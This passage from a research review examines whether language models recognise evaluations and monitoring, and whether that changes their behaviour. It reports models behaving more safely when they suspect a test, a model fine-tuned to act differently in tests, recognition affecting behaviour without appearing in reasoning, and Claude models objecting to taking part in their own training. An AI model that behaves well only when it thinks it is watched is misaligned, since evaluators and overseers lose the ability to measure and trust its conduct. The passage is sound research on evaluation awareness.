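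Their attempt to stop models classifying prompts as tests provides somewhat better evidence. An editing model replaced wording associated with tests in 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests. The three smallest models then changed their answers in 47 to 60 per cent of cases, and the other three in 39 to 48 per cent. The larger models may therefore rely a little less on wording, but the ranges overlap, and the edits may also have removed genuine clues to the prompts' purpose.

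These three studies don't separate format from context, so they can't show that larger models are better at recognising tests *as* tests. Nayan and colleagues did both kinds of measurement and found that size made little difference on the ordinary chats, where a model ten times larger scored only about 0.07 higher. Within a family, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than the pretrained-only one. Post-training may improve recognition, or it may just teach models to answer the question.

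### Does suspecting a test change what a model does?

If a model's representation of testing functions as a concept, it should affect the model's behaviour in a way that depends on what the test seems to be about. Similarly, a person who realises that her job interview has started during the taxi ride will usually change how she talks to the driver. The findings of two 2026 studies appear to conflict on whether models change their behaviour in this way.

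One is by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK institute. As Bharadwaj and Kirk summarise it, newer open-weight models mention being evaluated more often, and this inflates their measured safety. The size of such an effect depends on two things:

inflation = share of responses that mention a test × difference in harmful answers due to the suspicion

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 per cent of requests when it doesn't suspect a test and 10 per cent when it does (the numbers are invented). If it voices suspicion in 40 per cent of its responses, the benchmark understates the rate of harmful answers by 4 percentage points. If a newer model voices suspicion in 80 per cent, the error doubles to 8 points, even though suspicion affects each answer no more than before.

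In the other study, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff tested eight open-weight models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning that had none, and compared the effect with that of an unrelated reflective sentence inserted in the same place. They also cut sentences about being evaluated where they occurred naturally and had the model continue from there. They found very small effects, which Jonnalagadda (2026) takes as the starting point for a draft follow-up on prompts.

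Inserting a sentence a third of the way through the reasoning changed almost nothing in the answers. Inserting it at the start had more effect, and made answers about politics more noncommittal by 11 points. Responses that spontaneously mentioned a test differed from those that didn't by at most 3.7 points. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

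The two studies differ in scope. Knecht and colleagues note that a parallel study with different conclusions, probably this one, based its causal results on a single model and a single benchmark, Kimi K2.5 on Fortress. A real effect there could disappear in an average over eight models and four benchmarks. Some of Knecht's models did show sizeable shifts, but these partly cancelled out. For example, the inserted sentence moved one model's political answers 26 points to the left, while other models became more noncommittal. The models also rarely gave unsafe answers to begin with, so suspecting a test could not make them much safer.

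Knecht's experiment also changes a sentence in the model's reasoning, but not necessarily what the model represents. When the researchers cut the suspicion out, most models needed several attempts to produce reasoning without it, and they often failed within the limit of 20. Whatever produced the sentence was apparently still there, so recognising a test could have a large effect even if deleting the sentence has a small one.

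*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides models' remarks about being tested into those about a test of the model's *abilities* and those about a test of its *boundaries*. On Fortress, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply with a request when it mentioned its abilities. A study that counts both kinds of remark as evaluation awareness could average away the difference and find no effect overall. We would expect such a difference if the model's concept of testing includes the test's purpose, since a candidate who thinks the examiner is checking her skill should behave differently from one who thinks the examiner is checking her honesty. But the request itself might produce both the remark and the compliance, because a request that reads like a puzzle may prompt a remark about abilities and also seem harmless enough to answer.

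Steering can change the representation more directly. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from internal features such as "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This is the expected result if suspicion had been restraining the model, but a model that is less alert to suspicious content might also be less alert to harm. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found a similar overlap in Kimi K2.5. Only one of four steering methods copied from Anthropic's model cards transferred to Kimi. That method, based on the contrast between fiction and reality, changed awareness and harmfulness together.

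The same work used a model fine-tuned to behave differently in tests. It separated a direction for recognising the situation from one for choosing the action. Steering along the recognition direction made the model behave more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in remarks about them. So recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning, at least in a model that has learned to connect recognition with behaviour.

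An experiment by Nayan and colleagues suggests that most models don't treat testing and real use as simple opposites. They gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18 per cent of the plain requests. Telling them that the situation was real reduced this to 12 per cent, and telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced it to 13 per cent. If the models were responding to the contrast between tests and reality, one would expect these statements to have opposite effects. Perhaps both suggest that the answer matters to somebody. That would fit the finding about o3 that whether something will score the response may matter more to a model than whether it is in a test.

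### Being monitored

There is very little evidence about whether models recognise being *monitored*, as distinct from being tested. The labels in the part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that the scaling studies used only distinguish testing from deployment, although its name includes "oversight" and Nayan and colleagues describe it as measuring whether a model can tell that it is under developer oversight. A company can monitor a deployed model too, so a high score doesn't show whether a model recognises monitoring.

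The transcript benchmarks can't help either, because they contain only recorded conversations, and there is no obvious way to collect unrecorded ones for comparison. The institute's staff logged their own coding sessions, and Li and colleagues took real chats from published collections. Knecht and colleagues counted remarks about being monitored together with remarks about being evaluated, so their results can't separate the two.

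Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios come a little closer. In some of them, the model had to help monitor or change an AI system, for instance by choosing the monitors that would flag its traffic. The researchers varied whether that system was the model itself or a different one. Overall, this made no difference to how often the models refused. The Opus 4.5 preview was somewhat more suspicious of the scenario when the system was the model itself, and it and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes objected to taking part in their own training, so they evidently recognised that the task was about them. But the results combine monitoring with retraining and replacement, so they don't show how a model responds to the thought that someone is watching it.

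Results on testing can't fill this gap, because suspecting a test and suspecting that staff are watching give a model different reasons to change its behaviour. A model that thinks it is in a test may conclude that nothing it does has real consequences, which could make it more reckless. If it thinks staff are reading its conversations with real customers, it could become more careful, because the consequences are real and someone may notice a mistake.

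Researchers could separate the concepts of being tested and being watched by varying both conditions in the same task. A model with access to a company's files could be told in its instructions either that the company is real or that the files are part of an exercise, and either that staff read the logs every day or that nobody does. In another version, the model would be told that a program backs up the logs every day, to check that it isn't just reacting to the word "logs". A model with separate concepts should become more careful about hidden misconduct when people read the logs of its real work, but not start saying that it is in a test. It should also recognise that the exercise can still be a test if nobody reads the logs but a script scores the result.
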